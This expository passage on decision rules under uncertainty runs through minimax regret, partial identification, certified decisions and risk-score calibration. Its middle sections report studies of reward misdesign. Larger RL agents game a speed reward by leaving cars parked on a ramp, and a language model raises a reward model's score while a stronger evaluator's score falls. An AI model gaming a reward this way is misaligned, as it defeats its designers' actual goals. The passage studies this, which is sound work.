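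Andrews and colleagues reach a related conclusion for estimates judged by squared error. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for a correct model, remains optimal in large samples if the researcher places no restrictions on how the model might be wrong, or restricts only the mean of certain sample averages. If she trusts the model enough to restrict their higher moments as well, the best estimator adds a linear correction. The framework also covers cases where the researcher trusts only some of the data. In one example, two teams run a trial, and she trusts one team to follow the protocol but allows the other team's data to have any distribution.

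### Sets of possible weights

Designers who are unsure of the outcome weights can use the same rules by naming a set of weights instead of a set of distributions and comparing worst cases over that set. For the three doses of the drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeding, suppose a major bleed counts as 1 and a stroke as between 1 and 4.

| Dose | Total if strokes count as 1 | Total if strokes count as 4 | Highest total | Highest regret |
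|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 165 | 165 | 55 |
| Medium | 37 | 112 | 112 | 2 |
| High | 50 | 110 | 110 | 13 |

Minimax regret selects the medium dose, whose regret is at most 2 per 1,000 patients. The designers only have to check the two ends of the weight's range, because each dose's total is linear in the weight, which makes its regret convex and therefore highest at one end. With several uncertain weights, they check the corners of the set of possible weights. Minimax selects the high dose. Each dose's total is highest when strokes count as 4, so minimax compares the doses only at that weight.

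Weights raise a difficulty that probabilities don't, because their scale is arbitrary. Suppose a patient's risk is known to be 8%, and the designers think a missed stroke is between 5 and 20 times as bad as an unneeded intervention. They choose the option with the lower maximum regret. If they fix the loss of an unneeded intervention at 1, the maximum regret is 0.68 from waiting and 0.52 from intervening, so they intervene. If they instead fix the loss of a missed stroke at 10, the loss of an unneeded intervention ranges from 0.5 to 2. The maximum regret is then 0.34 from waiting and 1.04 from intervening, so they wait. The range of ratios is the same in both cases. Multiplying a single loss function by a constant changes no decision, but here each candidate loss function is multiplied by a different constant. Designers can avoid the problem only if they are sure how important one of the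 harms is and use it as the unit.

A set can also contain pairs of a distribution and a loss function. Suppose the clinic allows risks from 3% to 13% for the patient with the 8% forecast, and losses from 7 to 11 for a missed stroke. If only the risk is uncertain, the highest regret from waiting is 0.30. If only the loss is uncertain, it is zero, because waiting is right at 8% even if a missed stroke has a loss of 11. If both are uncertain, it is 0.56, more than the sum of the two. Waiting is still the minimax-regret choice, since the regret from intervening could be as high as 0.76.

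### When data can't settle the question

More data about other populations may never reveal the best action for the population of interest. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a government that has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. The government assumes that the effects in two countries differ by at most a constant times the difference in their characteristics. Even if it knew the other countries' effects exactly, it might not be able to tell whether the effect at home is positive or negative. Economists call this partial identification.

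The standard criteria give little help in this setting. With normally distributed estimates, every decision rule is admissible, even one that adopts the policy only if the first estimate is between 3 and 4. If a rule A dominated a rule B, the two would have to adopt the policy equally often on average whenever the foreign effects leave the sign of the effect at home open. Otherwise A would do worse than B in some case: when the effect at home is negative if A adopted more often, and when it is positive if A adopted less often. This holds for a whole region of possible foreign effects. With normal errors, two rules that adopt equally often on average throughout such a region must make the same choice for almost all data, so A can't dominate B. By contrast, when the data identify the effect of a single policy, every rule other than a simple cutoff is dominated.

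Minimax has the opposite fault. If the status quo has a known value and the policy might do harm, the minimax rule keeps the status quo whatever the data show, which Savage criticised in 1951. This depends on the known value, because if both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically minimax. Minimax can also ignore the data in favour of acting. If the clinic's forecasts could be off by more than 11.1 percentage points, its minimax rule intervenes on everyone, even a patient with a forecast of zero, because the expected loss from waiting could then exceed 1 and the expected loss from intervening never does.

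Minimax regret uses the data but may not give a single answer. For the patient at 8%, suppose the clinic can treat a random share s of patients like her. The regret per patient is 0.7s if the true risk is 3%, and 0.3(1 − s) if it is 13%. The two are equal at s = 0.3, where the highest regret is 0.21 instead of 0.30. The government cannot avoid this kind of hedging when the possible difference between countries is large compared with the sampling error. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, infinitely many rules then achieve the lowest worst-case regret, and none of them uses a simple cutoff.

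The optimal rules can disagree. In a case calibrated to an earlier study, the policy's effect at home could differ from its effect in the most similar country by up to 18.75 units, and the estimate from that country has a standard error of 3.9. If the estimate is 19, one optimal rule applies the policy to everyone and another applies it to about 91% of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the first because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates.

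These results assume a fixed limit on the difference between the population in the data and the target population. Adusumilli objects that this limit has no basis in axioms, is hard to calibrate, and implies that a given difference is equally plausible wherever the true effect lies. His own criterion gives a single answer, the usual one, whatever the radius, but he gets that answer by penalising departures from a model in which the trial population represents the target. A government with a definite reason to think that two countries differ by up to 18.75 units has information that his criterion does not use.

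### Pessimism and the choice of the set

Minimax limits the worst-case loss but can add a lot to the average loss. For the patient with a forecast risk of 8%, the expected loss from intervening is 0.20 higher than from waiting if the forecast is right. It is 0.70 higher if her true risk is 3% and 0.30 lower if it is 13%. If every risk in that range is equally likely, intervening raises the clinic's average loss by 0.20 per patient and lowers the worst-case loss by 0.30. That could be reasonable for a clinic that would have to close after a very bad year, but a clinic with many patients and many independent forecast errors will mostly just incur the extra 0.20 per patient.

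The usual reply is that a smaller set makes the rule less pessimistic, but the decision-maker then has to justify its size, which old data can't determine if the shift lies in the future. The set's shape also affects the decision. Suppose the clinic keeps its 8% forecast but allows a 5% chance that the forecast is worthless and the risk could be anything. Statisticians call this an ε-contamination set. The risk can then range from 7.6% to 12.6%, and the highest regret is 0.26 from waiting and 0.24 from intervening. The minimax-regret choice is now to intervene, even though this range is half as wide as the earlier one, because it extends further above the forecast than below and its midpoint is just over 10%.

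Making the set larger or smaller does not help if it is in the wrong place. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews a study that tested interest-rate rules on four models of the American economy. Complex rules tuned to one model often did poorly in the others, while simple rules that set the change in the interest rate did well in all four. But all four models assumed rational expectations and slowly adjusting prices or wages. When other economists tried rules of this type in a model with flexible prices and frictions in financial markets, they found large regions where an interest-rate rule made the economy explosive or left its path undetermined. The simple rules were robust only within the family of models in the first study.

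### Caution and aggression

Whether a decision-maker should do more or less under uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. People often assume that being less sure means doing less, which Hansen and Sargent call a misplaced wisdom in policy-making. For example, a central bank faces a deviation of 1 from its target and can offset an amount a, which adds a² to its loss. The remaining deviation carries over to the next period and adds its square to the loss. With no uncertainty, the total loss is (1 − a)² + a², and the best action is 0.50.

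If the strength of the bank's instrument is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the best action falls to 0.33, much as the cautious rule for noisy estimates reduces the action. If instead the instrument is reliable but the persistence of the deviation is uncertain, with the same mean and standard deviation, the expected loss from whatever deviation remains doubles, so the best action rises to 0.67. Minimax moves the action further in the same direction in each case. If the uncertain quantity could be anything from 0 to 2, the bank does nothing in the first case and offsets 0.80 in the second.

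William Brainard published the argument for caution in 1967, and Ulf Söderström published the argument for aggression in 2002. Vansteenberghe stresses that the two arguments apply to different uncertainties, so they are not competing estimates of one quantity. Advice to use a robust rule is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which errors the rule should be robust to. Vansteenberghe also reports that the adjustments are often small when economists estimate the uncertainty from data. In one model, uncertainty about every coefficient reduced the best response by only 2.5%.

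### Certified decisions

Instead of changing the rule, an analyst can attach a guarantee to its recommendation. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, consider a manager who asks an analyst for a recommended action and an upper limit R on its loss. The limit is a certificate if it holds with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the truth within the analyst's assumptions. The manager also has a safe default with a known loss C, and all losses are between 0 and 1. She adopts the recommendation only if R is no larger than C. When the certificate is valid, she therefore loses at most C. It fails with probability at most α, and then she loses at most 1. Her expected loss is at most

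C + α(1 − C)

If her current procedure has a loss of 0.30 and the certificate holds with probability 95%, her expected loss is at most 0.335. She can use the recommendation without understanding the analyst's methods, and she risks an increase of at most 0.035.

The analyst can produce a certificate by constructing a confidence set for the unknown quantities and choosing the action with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. Andrews and Chen prove that, for any certificate produced another way, some confidence set gives a limit at least as low, because every certificate already defines a confidence set, made up of all the values at which the loss would be within the limit. The analyst can also give the manager the confidence set and let her apply her own loss function, which helps when the two disagree about weights. For losses with no upper bound, Andrews and Chen develop a different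 certificate, which requires the ratio of the loss to the limit to average at most 1.

A certificate limits how often the analyst may be wrong, but it needn't be useful. An analyst who nearly always reports a limit of 1 satisfies the definition but recommends nothing the manager would adopt. The 95% guarantee also requires that the data come from the environment where the manager will act, or that the confidence set allow for the difference. If an analyst computes an ordinary confidence interval from last year's patients and the patients then change, the certificate can fail much more than 5% of the time.

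### Testing whether a standing decision is still good

Organisations often keep a decision for years because changing it is expensive. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes RADAR, a test of whether such a decision is still good enough to keep. RADAR checks whether the decision's regret in the new environment exceeds a tolerance. Most monitoring tests check whether the data have changed, but many changes leave the best decision the same.

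The analyst knows the form of the loss function but not the weights, so she first finds weights under which the standing decision would have been best in the old environment. She then splits the new data in half to avoid the optimizer's curse. She uses one half to find the best decision for the new environment and the other to estimate how much worse the standing decision is.

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on a shop that divided shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, with pictures of individual products representing demand. They first changed the kinds of clothing in demand but kept each group's share the same, so the old division remained best. Under the largest change, RADAR raised a false alarm in 6% of 50 runs, while a general test for changed data raised one in every run. They then changed the shares so that the old division was wrong but its cost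 hardly changed. RADAR detected the largest such change in 68% of runs, while a test that tracked the decision's cost detected it in 4%.

They also applied RADAR to the boundaries of Atlanta's police zones in effect from December 2011 to March 2019. With a tolerance of 20%, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a test for changes in the data raised one at every date. Another study found that the variance of workload between zones rose by 18% in 2017, and the new zones reduced workload imbalance by 43%. The alarm came before both the rise in variance and the rezoning, but this is a single case, and the researchers already knew the outcome.

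Several sets of weights may make the old decision look optimal, and they can imply different regrets in the new environment. Zheng and colleagues compute the range of these regrets. If the whole range is above or below the tolerance, the weights don't need to be known more precisely. If the tolerance falls inside the range, no amount of new data can show whether the regret is tolerable, and someone has to find out more about what the designers wanted.

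The method also assumes that the original decision was optimal. The clinic that tuned its threshold to 19% to compensate for a score that overstated risk violates that assumption. An analyst who inferred the clinic's weights from that threshold would find no regret after the base rate rose, even though the threshold was by then wrong.

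## Simulations and experiments with wrong weights

The bounds on regret from wrong weights take the size of the error as given. Designers can't calculate that size without knowing the true weights. Researchers have instead watched people set weights, checked the weights in published designs, and trained agents on objectives known to be wrong.

### How people set weights

Decision analysts often measure each harm on a scale from the best available option to the worst and ask people how much weight each scale should get. The right weight depends on how far apart the two ends are. If the options differ by only a few strokes, strokes should get a small weight, however bad a stroke is. In experiments by Martin Weber, Rüdiger von Nitzsch, Gregory Fischer and others, people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed.

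The three doses of the stroke drug show how much harm this can do. Suppose a stroke is twice as bad as a major bleed. Across the doses, strokes range from 20 to 40 per 1,000 patients, a difference equivalent to 40 bleeds, and bleeds range from 5 to 30, a difference of 25. The weights on strokes and bleeds should therefore be in the ratio 1.6 to 1. Now suppose the manufacturer withdraws the low dose. Strokes then range only from 20 to 25, a difference equivalent to 10 bleeds, and bleeds range from 12 to 30, a difference of 18, so the ratio should fall to 0.56 to 1. Designers who keep 1.6 to 1 are in effect treating a stroke as 5.8 times as bad as a bleed. They choose the high dose when the medium one is better, and their regret is equivalent to 8 bleeds per 1,000 patients. They would choose correctly with any ratio below 1 to 1.

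In the experiments, people also gave a harm more total weight when it was split into several items. Suppose the clinic's designers weight the complications, lost work and anxiety from an unneeded intervention separately instead of together, and the total rises by half. The cost ratio then falls from 9:1 to 6:1 and the threshold rises from 10% to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the harms.

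### Crash rates implied by driving rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a loss with its sign reversed, and designers usually build it as a weighted sum. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars. For nine of them, they had enough information to calculate the total reward for a whole journey.

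The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward. This can happen when the total reward for driving half the route exceeds the penalty for the collision.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a completed journey scores 1, a crash scores −9 and staying parked scores 0. Driving has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 10%, the same threshold as the clinic's. At that threshold, the car completes an average of nine journeys for every crash. If each journey is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, it crashes once every 95 km on average.

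Knox and colleagues compared the tolerated crash rates with estimates for American drivers. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. When crashes are rare, the tolerated crash rate is roughly proportional to the value of a journey divided by the penalty for a crash. If society demands that cars be at least as safe as a drunk teenage driver, the strictest penalty is therefore too small by a factor of about 2,000. By comparison, the clinic's designers who wrote 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 were off by a factor of 2.25. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

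Designers may have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because an agent that still drives badly can learn from a heavy one that it should never move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Even with a low penalty, a trained car won't necessarily crash at the tolerated rate. If careful driving takes almost no extra time, a small penalty is enough to make it worthwhile, but a penalty set too low does harm when driving more safely means making less progress.

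Knox and colleagues found other faults that distort the weights. At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward functions that rewarded behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as results. They also warn against counting a harm twice. A designer who penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, much as people overweight a harm that appears as several items.

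Researchers described how they had designed the rewards used in eight publications. In every case, they had adjusted the weights or the list of attributes by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues point out that weights chosen this way may suit only the conditions of the test, including the learning algorithm and the length of training.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

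Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested that concern on a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to keep it fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a designer chooses only four numbers. A reward of 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly.

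The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different sets of four numbers and ranked the sets by how long the agents were fed. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the sets again. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor for later rewards from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by people, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

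With one of those rewards, one algorithm achieved 232,055 fed steps during training and another achieved 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the difference was so large. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still wide but had shrunk by almost half, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings in an hour. The reward had to work with the food and water in any two corners. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards made the intended behaviour optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. At least 11 participants had therefore chosen weights that worked in the easier environment but not in the harder one.

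One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. With the food and water far apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, which collects 0.5 on most steps. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the longest walk to the food takes nine steps, and the agent would become thirsty on the way about 61% of the time. Marklund and colleagues analysed the same problem in their three-state example, where a small reward for a means to an end made the agent give up on the end.

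Most participants (83%) chose at least some of their reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the algorithms maximise that sum. Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for things other than being fed, even though every available algorithm could learn from the exact reward.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the experiments with thousands of rewards, because the test was easy to fail. A participant failed if any reward she had tried and rejected beat her final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, with any of three standard algorithms. Rankings of rewards under different algorithms are nearly unrelated,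 so someone who tried four rewards and picked one at random would often fail too. The researchers also ran the test with their own settings instead of the participants'.

### Agents trained on nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when agents get better at optimising a wrong objective. They used simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood glucose and an Atari game, and defined nine pairs of a true reward and a wrong one across them. They trained agents on the wrong reward and scored them on the true one, while increasing the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

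| Error in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong relative weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal measured over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row includes an omitted attribute, because one of the epidemic rewards left out the political cost of restrictions.

Two of the misweighted rewards were for traffic. The true reward did not fall as the networks grew when the penalty for acceleration was too small, but it fell abruptly when the penalty for changing lanes was too small. Pan and colleagues don't explain the difference, although they found that highly correlated pairs of rewards caused no trouble. The bound for weighted sums suggests an explanation, which they did not test, because it depends on how far the policies differ on the misweighted harm. Cars in smoothly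 flowing traffic save time and also brake and accelerate less, so an agent that cuts journey times may reduce acceleration even if the penalty for acceleration is too small. But where a road narrows from four lanes to one, as in one of the simulations, a car might save time by weaving between lanes. Shorter journeys would then conflict with fewer lane changes, and their relative weights would matter.

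The rewards that passed this test may still have done harm. Elsewhere in the paper, one of the researchers classified policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Seven of the ten policies trained on a misweighted reward for a merging road were problematic. That reward was probably the one that penalized acceleration too little. One of the Atari rewards gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did no worse with it, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the agent's true reward rose and then fell.

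The clearest abrupt change was on the merging road, where the agent controlled some of the cars. The true reward penalised long journeys, and the wrong one rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Suppose 20 cars on the highway would travel at 90 km/h if a 21st stayed on the ramp, and all 21 would travel at 80 km/h if it merged. Keeping the car on the ramp raises the average speed from 80 to 86 km/h, but the true reward penalises this because the car never finishes its journey.

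The change is abrupt because a more capable agent has more policies to choose from, and it switches as soon as it can carry out one that scores slightly higher on the wrong reward, even if the true reward is far lower. Similarly, the surgeons' new technique in the earlier example looked best under weights that had worked for every older operation. Tests on a weaker agent can't reveal the problem if that agent never finds the harmful policy.

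Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent they trusted. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen harmful policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. In the epidemic simulation, one detector scored 88% and another 45%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

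### Inverse reward design

Designers may not be able to foresee every environment, but they usually know which one they had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should use this information to work out how far it can trust its designers' weights. In their example, an engineer gives a robot a reward for reaching a target quickly and preferring dirt paths to grass, and tests it where there is only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it takes the reward literally, it drives through the lava.

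Write ŵ for the weights the designers wrote and w for a candidate set of true weights. Let φ(ŵ) be the average amount of each attribute that results when a robot optimises ŵ in the design environment. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write weights that lead to good results there:

P(ŵ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ(ŵ))

The product w · φ(ŵ) is the true value of the robot's behaviour, and β measures how reliably the designers choose good weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate:

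P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights the designers could have written. Dividing by it prevents the method from favouring candidates that give every behaviour a high value.

The design environment contained no lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero whatever reward the designers wrote. The candidate weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and seeing the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that weight. A robot that plans cautiously will avoid the lava because it might be very bad.

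The same reasoning helps with the hospital whose designers counted 3 for each day in hospital and nothing for lost work. Their choice fits any weights for which one hospital day plus two days of lost work add up to 3, because all such weights give the old operations the same totals. Under these weights, the surgeons' new technique has a loss between 3 and 15, while the operation it would replace always has a loss of 9. A minimax rule keeps the old operation, which is the right choice under the true weights of 1 and 1. Minimax regret gives a tie, because the maximum regret is 6 for either operation. Inverse reward design identifies which weights are uncertain, but the robot still needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty.

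Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did substantially better than following the designed reward literally. They approximate Z(w) because calculating it exactly requires working out how the robot would behave under every set of weights the designers might have written, which is impractical for large problems.

Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach, since many experts wrote rewards that worked in only some arrangements of the grid. But inverse reward design assumes that designers do roughly well in the environment they have in mind, and five of the 30 experts failed even when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Designers who tune weights by trial and error may also be compensating for a particular learning algorithm, and a robot that assumes a near-perfect optimiser would then misread those weights as judgments about what matters.

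### Robust regret for language models

Developers of language models face a version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As the language model changes, its answers become unlike those that people compared, and the reward model may be less accurate on them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising during training while the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then fell.

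Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret. For each prompt, they allow the true rewards of the possible answers to differ from the reward model's scores by a total of at most δ. The language model chooses how often to give each answer, and training aims to minimise the worst-case regret. Suppose there are three answers with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5:

| Rule | How often it gives each answer | Reward if the scores are right | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
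|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Minimax | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Minimax regret | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Minimax divides the probability equally between the first two answers, whichever has the higher score, because an equal split gives the best protection against an error in either. Minimax regret still favours the first answer. Here, minimax has a higher worst-case regret than the expected-loss rule.

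Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, minimax regret achieves at least as much true reward as minimax. This is a limited argument for minimax regret, because always giving the top-ranked answer is better than either rule when the ranking is correct, and hedging is useful only when the ranking may be wrong.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the method approximates the rule from samples. It adds a bonus to each sampled answer's score, then trains the model with GRPO, an existing algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The bonus estimates where the most damaging reward error would fall, which tends to be on high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives. In the version that worked best, δ also increases as the model moves away from its starting point.

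The researchers tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it with one reward model and evaluated it with a larger one, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of pairs. Averaged over five runs, the highest improvement measured by the larger reward model was 1.43 for the best version of minimax regret, 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO (an older standard method) and 0.79 for minimax. A simpler version of minimax regret reached only 1.17, less than GRPO or PPO, so the gain depended on how the researchers approximated the rule and set δ.

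Even the best version did not remove the problem. At its peak, the improvement measured by the training reward model was 2.53, although the two reward models may not use exactly the same scale. Each method's result also comes from its best point during training, which developers would need a trustworthy evaluator to identify. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to tune their method's settings.

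### When a robust rule beats the expected-loss rule

The language-model experiment compares rules under only one reward error, so it can't show how large an error has to be before robustness is worthwhile. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) varied the size of the error, but only for errors in the forecast. They left out errors in the costs, which they say bring separate computational difficulties.

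Blesch and Eisenhauer simulate a well-known economic model of a manager who runs a fleet of buses. Each month he can do basic maintenance on a bus, which costs more as its mileage rises, or replace the engine, which has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. He doesn't know how far the bus will travel next month. Under the expected-loss rule, he treats the mileage frequencies in his records as the true probabilities. Under a robust rule, he plans for the worst distribution in a KL ball around them. Blesch and Eisenhauer set the ball's radius using 55 records for each level of mileage and a confidence level, which is the probability that the ball contains the true distribution.

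The manager replaced engines later under the more cautious rules. At 75,000 miles, the probability that he chose basic maintenance was 25% under the expected-loss rule, 33% under a robust rule with 50% confidence, and 43% under a robust rule with 95% confidence.

Blesch and Eisenhauer then made the true distribution steadily worse for the manager by taking it from the edge of a ball and raising the ball's confidence level step by step. The expected-loss rule did best at first. The 50% robust rule overtook it once the truth was beyond the edge of the 20% ball, and the 95% robust rule overtook it at about the edge of the 50% ball. With three possible monthly mileages, these crossovers are at KL divergences of about 0.004 and 0.013. The robust rules were designed for divergences of about 0.013 and 0.054, so each began to beat the expected-loss rule when the error was between a quarter and a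 third of the size it was designed for.

Blesch and Eisenhauer chose the most harmful distribution at each distance, so the crossover at 20% doesn't show that the robust rule would usually do better, even though sampling error alone would put the truth outside that ball 80% of the time. Some errors of the same size make the buses cheaper to run than the manager expects.

They therefore ran a second simulation across the whole range of possible mileage distributions, with 100 samples of 55 records from each. When they gave every distribution equal weight, the expected-loss rule had the best average result. Among the robust rules, the one with a 36% confidence level had the best worst case, and the one with a 10% level had the lowest maximum regret. Even a decision-maker who cared only about the worst case would have been too cautious with the customary 95%.

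They also report that the expected-loss rule did about 14% worse than the manager expected when the truth was at the edge of the 95% ball. Part of this shortfall was unavoidable because buses that travel further cost more under any rule, so the 14% is not the rule's regret.

### Who chooses the true loss

A simulation can measure regret exactly, because the experimenter sets the true loss. In the bus simulation, Blesch and Eisenhauer set the maintenance and replacement costs higher than the original study had estimated, because uncertainty about mileage had little effect on the manager's decisions at the estimated costs. The crossover points therefore apply to the problem with the higher costs.

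Some of the failures that Pan and colleagues found also depend on their choice of true reward. In their glucose simulation, the wrong reward measured a patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more overall. It was worse for the patient the researchers had in mind, who had to minimise her bills, but a patient with good insurance might prefer it.

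In the epidemic simulation, an agent with a larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. Someone who gave that penalty less weight could conclude that the larger network had done better.

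The share of wrong rewards that did harm, five out of nine, also does not indicate how often real designers' errors do harm, because Pan and colleagues wrote the rewards themselves to study different kinds of error. In the language-model experiment, the true reward was the output of a second reward model, so a method that raises that score does not necessarily produce answers that people prefer.

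The driving study avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't need a complete true loss. Almost everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crash, so a reward function that ranks the crash higher must be wrong. Passing this test doesn't show that a reward function's weights are good, however. Two of the nine driving rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but the crash rate acceptable under either was still far higher than a drunk teenager's.

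## Risk scores in changed populations

Medical researchers have tested many risk scores at new hospitals and in later years. They usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if every forecast halved. But a clinic that intervenes above 10% would stop treating patients whose original forecasts were between 10% and 20%.

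### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the decisions themselves. Suppose a clinic uses a threshold t for N patients. Among those it treats, TP would have had the event (true positives) and FP would not (false positives). Then

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the last factor is 1/9, so nine unneeded interventions cancel out one caught stroke. If a missed stroke counts nine times as much as an unneeded intervention, the clinic's expected loss per patient is 9 × (event rate − net benefit), so the policy with the higher net benefit always has the lower expected loss.

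Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit if the event rate is above the threshold and a negative one if it is below. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, call a score clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of either of these defaults.

A score beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above t, and beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the other patients is below t. A decision-calibrated score therefore can't be harmful. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, give the same guarantee for what they call moderate calibration, which is ordinary calibration as used in the earlier sections.

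### Simulated miscalibration

Van Calster and Vickers simulated populations of 500,000 people with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%. Each person had one normally distributed predictor, which was higher on average among people who had the event. The researchers calculated the true risks from the formula for the predictor's distribution, then distorted them in four ways, making them too high, too low, too extreme (overfitting) or too close to the average (underfitting). None of the distortions changed how people ranked by risk, so the AUC stayed the same.

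Their main example has an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. In one version, the score divides everyone's odds by 2.7, so a true risk of 20% appears as 8.4%. Their set-up implies these results for 1,000 patients at a threshold of 10%:

| Policy | Events caught | Unneeded interventions | Loss at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 181 | 498 | 669 |
| Score that underestimates risk | 124 | 196 | 877 |
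| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |

The clinic would do better treating everyone than using the underestimating score. Using the score produces a regret of 208 per 1,000 patients. Its forecasts are 10.5 percentage points too low on average, so the threshold bound, 10 times the forecast error, is 1,050 per 1,000 patients, about five times the actual regret.

Overestimating risk leads to too much treatment, which can do harm at high thresholds. If the score multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the clinic treats above 40%, its net benefit is −0.029, compared with 0.026 for the calibrated score and zero for treating no one. Overfitted scores can do harm at both low and high thresholds, because they understate low risks and overstate high ones.

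Underfitted scores did worse than calibrated ones but were never harmful. When the threshold is well below the event rate, few patients have an underfitted score below it, and their true risks are even lower than forecast. Leaving them untreated is right, so using the score does at least as well as treating everyone. The same argument applies in reverse at high thresholds.

Van Calster and Vickers also found that harm was less common when the threshold was close to the event rate. A good score can lose the most net benefit there before it does harm, because both defaults have a net benefit of about zero. At a threshold of 20%, the score that multiplies the odds by 2.7 still has a net benefit of 0.048, compared with 0.077 when calibrated.

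### Harmful scores in real data

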